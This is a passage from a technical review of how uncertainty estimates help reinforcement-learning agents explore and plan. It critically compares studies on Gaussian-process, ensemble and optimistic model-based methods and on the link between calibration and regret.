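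They also tested it on Bsuite, a collection of 468 small tasks, with 30 runs of each. On the 62 tasks that measure exploration, it matched an ensemble of 20 networks while using a twentieth of the parameters. The plain Q-network did barely better than random actions on those tasks, but somewhat better than both other agents on the tasks that vary the scale of the rewards.

In ablations, performance dropped when the agent acted by epsilon-greedy instead of Thompson sampling. It also dropped a lot when the targets used the mean weights instead of sampled ones, which fits the argument that uncertainty must pass back through time. The method differs from a Bayesian last layer in its uncertain hidden weights and its sampled targets, and these differences could explain its success.

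The method's error bars still required careful choices of exploration settings and activation function. Schmitt and colleagues searched for the settings across powers of ten from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{10}$, although performance was stable over several orders of magnitude around the chosen values. The method also did much worse with ordinary ReLUs than with leaky ones, which keep a small slope when inactive. An inactive ordinary ReLU has zero gradient, and the method assigns a very large variance to weights whose gradients are close to zero.

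### Deep kernels and deep Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process can also replace the output layer of a Q-network. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) gave each action its own Gaussian process with learned inducing points, on top of shared hidden layers. It compared this deep kernel agent with agents based on dropout, an ensemble and an evidential network, which estimates how common a state's features were in training. The tasks were balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a spacecraft, with five runs of each.

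With epsilon-greedy exploration, all four agents learned at about the same speed. A plain Q-network was not among the four, so we can't tell from this whether any of them improves on one. Charpentier and colleagues also let the agents sample from their uncertainty. All but the deep kernel agent separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and those three learned much faster when they sampled from epistemic uncertainty. Sampling from aleatoric uncertainty gave low and unstable rewards.

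The deep kernel's uncertainty was very good at detecting states made of random noise, far better than the ensemble's or dropout's. But it did not fall steadily as the agent gained experience; only the evidential network's did. This is a serious weakness for exploration, because an agent needs its uncertainty to fall in order to tell when it has explored enough.

Gaussian processes can choose actions as well as estimate values. In an actor-critic method, the actor selects actions and the critic estimates values, which are used to judge whether those actions did better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, limits how much the actor can change in each update. *Deep Gaussian Process Proximal Policy Optimization* (van der Lende and Cardenas-Cartagena, 2025) replaces PPO's networks with a deep Gaussian process, in which the outputs of one layer of Gaussian processes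 are the inputs of the next. Inducing points in each layer keep the computation manageable. The resulting agent, GPPO, samples its value estimates from the critic's predictive distribution, so updates vary more in uncertain states.

Both agents were trained three times on two simulated walking robots. The table shows the average return and its standard deviation over 100 test episodes, first under normal gravity and then under lunar gravity, which neither agent was trained on.

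| Robot and gravity | PPO | GPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, Earth | 655 ± 117 | 1,611 ± 686 |
| Walker2D, Moon | 914 ± 357 | 480 ± 218 |
| Humanoid, Earth | 300 ± 78 | 287 ± 21 |
| Humanoid, Moon | 499 ± 199 | 626 ± 60 |

With normal gravity, GPPO finished training far ahead of the other agent on Walker2D (2,525 to 742) but behind it on Humanoid (248 to 350). With lunar gravity, GPPO was behind on Walker2D and ahead on Humanoid. Three runs are too few to say whether either agent is generally better, and GPPO takes more computation.

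van der Lende and Cardenas-Cartagena describe its uncertainty as well calibrated, but their main evidence is that the randomness of its actions fell during training. An agent's actions become less random when it settles on a policy, whether or not it knows the alternatives are worse. On Humanoid, the randomness fell almost to zero while the returns stayed below PPO's. A better test would compare the predicted values with the returns that follow.

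### Learning rewards from preferences

Sometimes nobody can write down the reward, but people can say which of two attempts they prefer. The agent then learns a reward model from these comparisons. Each comparison takes a person's time, so sample efficiency here also means needing few of them.

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one attempt to another is $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between their total rewards. With a Bayesian last layer, $d = w^\top(\phi_1 - \phi_2)$, where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the summed features of the two attempts. This is two-class classification on the difference in features, so the Laplace approximation applies unchanged. As before, if the features differ equally, a comparison with a predicted probability near 50% adds far more information than one near 99%. But if two attempts have the same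 summed features, the model rates them equally good with no uncertainty, even if a person could easily tell them apart.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses ensembles instead of a last layer to estimate uncertainty. Its agent plans with learned models of the reward, later values and how the environment responds. It scores each possible plan by its predicted return plus a bonus for uncertainty in all three, much like an upper confidence bound. The agent also selects pairs of attempts for comparison that combine a high predicted reward with high uncertainty, and stops planning this way once it has used up its comparisons.

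On simulated robot-arm tasks, the agent needed fewer interactions to learn, on average, than methods that don't plan and planners without the uncertainty bonus. The comparison with other planners is more relevant here because planning itself can speed up learning. Nabail and colleagues also prove that the agent's average regret shrinks over time, but the proof assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes, and the experiments used ensembles. The answers came from the simulator's true reward rather than from people, who tire, contradict themselves, and may find the most uncertain comparisons the hardest to judge.

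## Does it help agents that learn a model of their environment?

Estimating the uncertainty of a learned model helps an agent most when rewards are rare or actions are penalised. When frequent rewards guide the agent towards its goal, planning without using uncertainty to direct exploration often works just as well. Most of this evidence comes from ensembles. The evidence for SFR, which converts a trained network into a sparse Gaussian process, comes from one simulated task.

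### Planning with a learned model

Most of the agents in the previous section learned values or policies directly from experience. A model-based agent also trains a dynamics model, $s_{t+1} \approx f(s_t, a_t)$, on the steps it has taken, to predict what its actions will do. A typical planner simulates many sequences of actions in this model, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the new state. Simulated steps require only computation, so model-based agents often need far fewer real interactions than model-free agents, which have no dynamics model.

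Learning the dynamics is a regression problem, so the methods from earlier sections apply directly. The training targets are next states the agent has observed, which avoids the problem of bootstrapping targets from its own network's estimates.

Planning makes prediction errors more harmful because a planner looks for the highest predicted return, so it tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's predictions of their returns have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 such plans, it will be about 3.9. If the model is overconfident, its uncertainty estimates won't show that these predictions are unreliable.

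Errors can also compound. If each simulated step enlarges earlier errors by 20%, an error in the first step is about six times as large ten steps later. Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, limit this by keeping simulations short and starting them from states the agent has actually visited.

### Averaging, sampling and optimism

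An agent can use a distribution over dynamics models in several ways. It can score each plan by its average return across the plausible models, which lowers the score of a plan that does well only by exploiting an error in one of them. It can plan with a single model drawn from the distribution, which is called Thompson sampling. Or it can be optimistic and favour plans that might turn out well or that lead to uncertain states.

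Suppose a robot can stay still, for a return of 0, or try a manoeuvre that carries an effort penalty of 1. The manoeuvre brings a reward of 5 in one out of ten equally plausible models and nothing in the rest. Its average return is −0.5, so an agent that maximises average return across the models stays still and never collects the data that could change its estimate. Thompson sampling tries the manoeuvre in about one episode in ten. An optimistic agent tries it immediately because the return could be 4. If the manoeuvre fails, the agent updates its model and can stop trying.

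Averaging therefore gives some protection against model errors but no reason to explore. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, classify it as greedy planning for this reason. Their own optimistic method, H-UCRL, lets the planner choose the outcome of an action as well as the action itself. If the model predicts a next state with mean $\mu$ and epistemic standard deviation $\sigma$, the simulated next state is

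$$\mu(s, a) + \beta\, \sigma(s, a)\, \eta,$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and the planner can set $\eta$ anywhere between −1 and 1. With a mean position of 2, a standard deviation of 0.3 and $\beta = 2$, the planner can pick any position from 1.4 to 2.6. An ordinary planner can treat $\eta$ as an extra control, although the robot only carries out the real action.

This adds one control for every variable in the state. A simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 67 state variables would need 88 controls. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, avoid the extra controls by planning with the mean model and adding a bonus for uncertainty to each reward:

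$$r(s, a) + \lambda \lVert \sigma(s, a) \rVert.$$

They proved that, for Gaussian-process models and a large enough $\lambda$, a plan's score is very likely to be at least as high as its true return. The bonus therefore also makes the agent optimistic. In their tests with Gaussian processes, H-UCRL took about three times as much computation.

### SFR on one cart-pole task

Scannell and colleagues tested SFR on a simulated cart that has to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. They replaced every reward below 0.6 with zero, so the agent got no signal from small improvements. Each agent started with one episode of random actions, and the model-based agents retrained their dynamics models after every episode.

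The dynamics model was a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, which SFR summarised with 128 inducing points. The planner simulated 256 action sequences of five steps each, combined the best 32, and repeated this five times. A learned value function estimated the rewards beyond the fifth step. The agent explored by planning with functions sampled from SFR's posterior.

| Agent | Source of uncertainty | Result |
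|---|---|---|
| SFR | Sparse Gaussian process | Solved the task in the fewest episodes |
| Linearised Laplace | Gaussian over all weights | Solved the task, but more slowly |
| Ensemble of five networks | Disagreement between networks | Had not converged after 50 episodes |
| Single network | None | Did not always solve the task |
| DDPG, a model-free agent | None | Needed far more interactions, and some runs failed |

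Linearised Laplace and the single network both use the network's output as the mean prediction, so the comparison between them is the easiest to interpret. It suggests that sampling from a posterior helped the agent explore. SFR's lead over linearised Laplace is harder to explain because SFR computes a different mean and a different variance, and either could be responsible. Scannell and colleagues suggest that sampling functions instead of weights may have helped.

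The ensemble's slow learning is weak evidence about the quality of its uncertainty. Its networks had 128 hidden units instead of 64, a learning rate ten times lower and twice as many training steps. The ensemble agent also sampled the next state at every simulated step from a Gaussian fitted to the five predictions. Curi and colleagues classify this as greedy planning because the agent never commits to one plausible model. The ensemble may therefore have learned slowly because of how the planner used its uncertainty.

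Scannell and colleagues do not state how many random starts they used, so it is hard to judge how much of SFR's lead was due to chance. They infer from the fast learning that SFR's uncertainty estimates are high-quality, but they do not report the dynamics model's calibration or NLPD. They also fixed the noise variance at 1, although a simulated cart and pole have little or no noise. SFR's error bars may therefore have guided exploration well without being calibrated.

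The experiment shows that SFR's uncertainty can guide exploration on a small control problem. It covered only one task, so it doesn't establish whether SFR would also come first on others or work for a robot with dozens of joints. Rankings can change between tasks, as the deep Gaussian process agent's did between the two walking robots.

### When optimism helps

Curi and colleagues compared greedy planning, Thompson sampling and optimism using the same kinds of dynamics model. One task was to swing up a pendulum, with rewards given only near the top. When actions carried no penalty, all three strategies succeeded because random movements were enough to find the reward.

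They then penalized the agent for using its motor, which made staying still better than any small movement. With a penalty weight of 0.1, greedy planning succeeded only sometimes. At 0.2, only the optimistic agent swung the pendulum up. Optimistic planning worked reliably with Gaussian processes and with two kinds of ensemble.

Thompson sampling also explores, but it fails at the higher penalty. Curi and colleagues suggest that this is because five networks are too few to represent all the plausible models. Suppose a manoeuvre has two difficult steps, and one network predicts success only at the first while another predicts success only at the second. Thompson sampling uses one network for the whole plan, so it never predicts that the manoeuvre will succeed. H-UCRL can plan for success at both steps, because it chooses a prediction for each step separately from the range that the whole ensemble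 allows. It therefore needs good error bars only for single steps, whereas Thompson sampling needs models that are plausible over a whole episode.

On two simulated robot-arm tasks, reaching for a target and pushing an object, all three strategies did equally well over five random starts. The rewards fell smoothly with distance, so the agent could learn which way to improve even from a poor attempt. Earlier theory also shows that greedy planning can be enough when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. When Curi and colleagues made the reaching task's reward sparse, optimism did better, particularly with larger action penalties.

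Exploration can still help when rewards are frequent. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the optimistic agent learned faster than the others even without an action penalty. Curi and colleagues suggest that optimism also helps agents explore complex dynamics.

They also proved that the average regret of H-UCRL shrinks towards zero when the dynamics model is a well-calibrated Gaussian process. But the bound includes a factor raised to the power of the number of steps in an episode. If that factor were 2, a 50-step episode would multiply the bound by about $10^{15}$. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how quickly a real agent will learn. Sukhija and colleagues removed a similar exponential factor from their own bound, but the experiments are still better evidence.

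### Agents with and without an uncertainty bonus

Sukhija and colleagues added their bonus to three existing agents and compared each with the same agent without it. They used an ensemble of dynamics models for tasks where the agent observes positions and speeds directly. On mountain-car and cart-pole tasks with sparse rewards, the agent with the bonus succeeded, while agents that planned with the ensemble's mean or averaged returns over its members failed. Every version used a learned ensemble, so better predictions from ensembling are unlikely to explain the difference.

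The second agent, Dreamer, learns a model of its environment from images and performs well without an explicit estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It explores by rewarding randomness in its own actions. Adding the uncertainty bonus made little difference on most of the image-based tasks. It helped on the task of spinning an object with a robotic finger and on Venture, an Atari game with rare rewards on which ordinary Dreamer scored nothing.

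Sukhija and colleagues then added a penalty for large actions to the finger task and to an image-based cart-pole task. Ordinary Dreamer failed on both, while the version with the bonus earned much higher returns. A strong agent can therefore perform well on many benchmarks without explicit uncertainty but fail when random exploration is penalized.

The third agent drove a radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking position. It already used a Bayesian dynamics model and averaged over plausible predictions. In simulation, the bonus made little difference with dense rewards but helped more as rewards became rarer. On the real car, with sparse rewards, the agent with the bonus learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. Without the bonus, the agent succeeded in one of five attempts and in the other four learned to stay still.

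These comparisons show that adding the bonus helped, but not that the bonus had to come from well-calibrated uncertainty. A simpler measure of novelty might have worked too. The bonus also gives the agent an extra setting, $\lambda$, which Sukhija and colleagues tuned automatically in the state-based and image-based tasks. Some of the gain may come from this tuning.

### Other forms of optimism

HOT-GP, a model by Bayrooti and colleagues, is closer to the Gaussian-process methods in earlier sections. It uses a neural network to predict the next state and the reward, and a Gaussian process to model how far the true values may be from those predictions. It also represents correlations between the state and the reward. For example, if a robot earns more reward by moving forward, an optimistic estimate of its reward should be paired with a position further forward.

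Bayrooti and colleagues argue that an optimistic agent should take this relationship into account, because otherwise it could assume a high reward in a state where one is unlikely. They report that HOT-GP matched or improved sample efficiency on standard control tasks, and learned much faster when rewards were sparse, actions carried penalties or important regions were hard to reach. Curi and colleagues and Sukhija and colleagues found the same pattern with ensembles.

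Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, question the practice of adding a bonus to an estimated reward. In an unfamiliar state, the reward estimate may itself be wrong, yet it still counts in full. They use a weighted average instead:

$$(1 - P_U)\, \hat r + P_U\, \mathcal{E}.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $\mathcal{E}$ is the epistemic uncertainty, and $P_U$ rises from 0 to 1 as the uncertainty grows. If $P_U$ is 0.8, an error of 1 in the reward estimate changes the score by 0.2, whereas it would change the score by 1 if the score were the estimated reward plus a bonus. As the agent collects data, $P_U$ falls and the estimated reward counts for more.

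Ma and Lee proved that the method's regret is close to the best possible for problems with a finite number of states, once the agent has taken enough steps. They also report better sample efficiency on tasks with sparse rewards, long horizons and random outcomes. In the basic version of their analysis, uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits to a state and action, so it falls from 1 after the first visit to 0.1 after the hundredth. A neural network has no such simple count for a new image, so we can't conclude from the theory that a last layer or a sparse Gaussian process would work equally well.

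### Recalibrating a dynamics model

Better uncertainty estimates could also improve planning without encouraging exploration. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2019) tested this by recalibrating an agent's dynamics model on held-out data after each round of training. If outcomes fall below the model's 10th percentile 20% of the time, recalibration relabels that value as the 20th percentile.

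The original agent averages over an ensemble's predictions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated control task, the recalibrated version came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, using 50% fewer samples than the previous leading method. It also compared well with the original on two other such tasks.

On a cart-pole task, the recalibrated model's mean predictions were also more accurate, especially early in training. Recalibration can move the mean of a distribution by stretching one side more than the other. The faster learning could therefore come from better mean predictions as well as better uncertainty estimates.

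Malik and colleagues also simulated a shop that orders perishable goods, using sales data for 100 products from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. The agent lost one point for each item that spoiled and one for each item that customers wanted but could not buy. Recalibration reduced the total loss by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793, although they state the improvement as 14%. The original model had led the agent to order too little. After recalibration, unmet demand fell from 5.4% to 2.8% of the units shipped, while waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2%.

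In this simulation, the agent's orders did not affect demand, and the forecasting model was fitted to earlier sales, so the gain came from better planning rather than exploration. The result is therefore relatively clear evidence that better predictive distributions can improve decisions, although most of the uncertainty was probably aleatoric.

In theory, too, calibration has a limited role. Malik and colleagues proved that a policy has the same average value under a calibrated model as in the real environment. But the model must be calibrated on the states that the policy visits, and a planner considers policies that would visit new states. Predictions can also be correct on average without helping an agent choose, like a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated model can still work if it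 ranks the agent's actions correctly.

### Does better calibration lower regret?

Foldager, Jordahn and colleagues (2023) tested the link between calibration and decisions more directly in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*. Bayesian optimisation, like reinforcement learning, requires balancing exploration against exploitation, but in Bayesian optimisation a trial does not change the state from which the next one starts.

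They compared several models on 128 synthetic problems and on six problems of tuning machine-learning systems. Each search ran ten random trials, then 90 chosen using the model. The table shows the tuning results, averaged over three ways of choosing trials. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between predicted and observed frequencies. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Calibration error | Total regret | Total regret with recalibration |
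|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Random forest | 0.014 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Gaussian process | 0.014 | 1.60 | 1.84 |
| Larger variational network | 0.109 | 2.98 | 3.02 |
| Smaller variational network | 0.103 | 3.49 | 4.95 |

The deep ensemble had the lowest regret even though the Gaussian process was better calibrated. Across all models, higher calibration error correlated with higher regret, at 0.42 on the tuning problems and 0.28 on the synthetic ones. But when Foldager and colleagues controlled for the type of model, these correlations became −0.24 and −0.06. The original correlations arose largely because the variational networks were both badly calibrated and poor at finding good settings.

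Recalibrating during the search did not reduce average regret for any model, perhaps because there was too little data to do it reliably. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts that half of all outcomes will fall below some value. With 25 independent outcomes, the share that actually falls below it has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so recalibration may correct an error that doesn't exist. A reinforcement-learning agent can collect data from many thousands of steps, which may help explain why recalibration worked better for Malik and colleagues.

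Foldager and colleagues also multiplied every predicted standard deviation by a constant between 0.0001 and 100, leaving the mean prediction unchanged. Making the models less confident quickly increased regret for nearly all of them, while making them more confident did much less harm and sometimes helped. The constant that gave the best calibration did not give the lowest regret.

This experiment shows that the size of the error bars affects decisions, but changing their size also changes how much the agent explores. With an upper confidence bound, for example, doubling every standard deviation has the same effect as doubling the constant that controls exploration. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same constant also leaves the ranking of inputs by uncertainty unchanged, so the experiment does not test whether the model is uncertain in the right places, which is the main advantage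 Gaussian-process methods are supposed to offer.

### Isolating the quality of the uncertainty

A controlled experiment would give every agent the same mean prediction and planner, and change only the variance. Linearised Laplace and the fixed-mean Gaussian process would suit this design because both keep the network's output as their mean. Researchers could attach each method's variance to the same dynamics network and tune the weight of the exploration bonus separately for each method, using the same number of trials.

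Testing the agent with two artificial variances would make the results easier to interpret. A constant variance would add the same bonus to every plan of equal length, so the agent should behave as if it had no bonus. A shuffled variance would keep the sizes of the original error bars but assign them to the wrong inputs. If the agent learned as fast with the shuffled variance as with the original, it would not matter on that task which inputs had the larger error bars.

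Even then, the agents would visit different states after the first episode, so their networks would train on different data and their mean predictions would diverge. Researchers could avoid this by starting every agent from the same stored experience and letting each choose a single episode. They could then train the same model on each enlarged dataset and measure how well it plans. Repeating this from many starting datasets would show which variance leads to the most useful data.

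Foldager and colleagues came closest to this design. They changed only the overall scale of the standard deviation, and they did so in Bayesian optimisation. Among the tests on model-based agents, the closest is by Sukhija and colleagues, who turned the bonus on and off within the same agent. They tested whether using uncertainty helps, but did not compare good and bad estimates of it. Running their agent with one mean prediction and several variances would test both.
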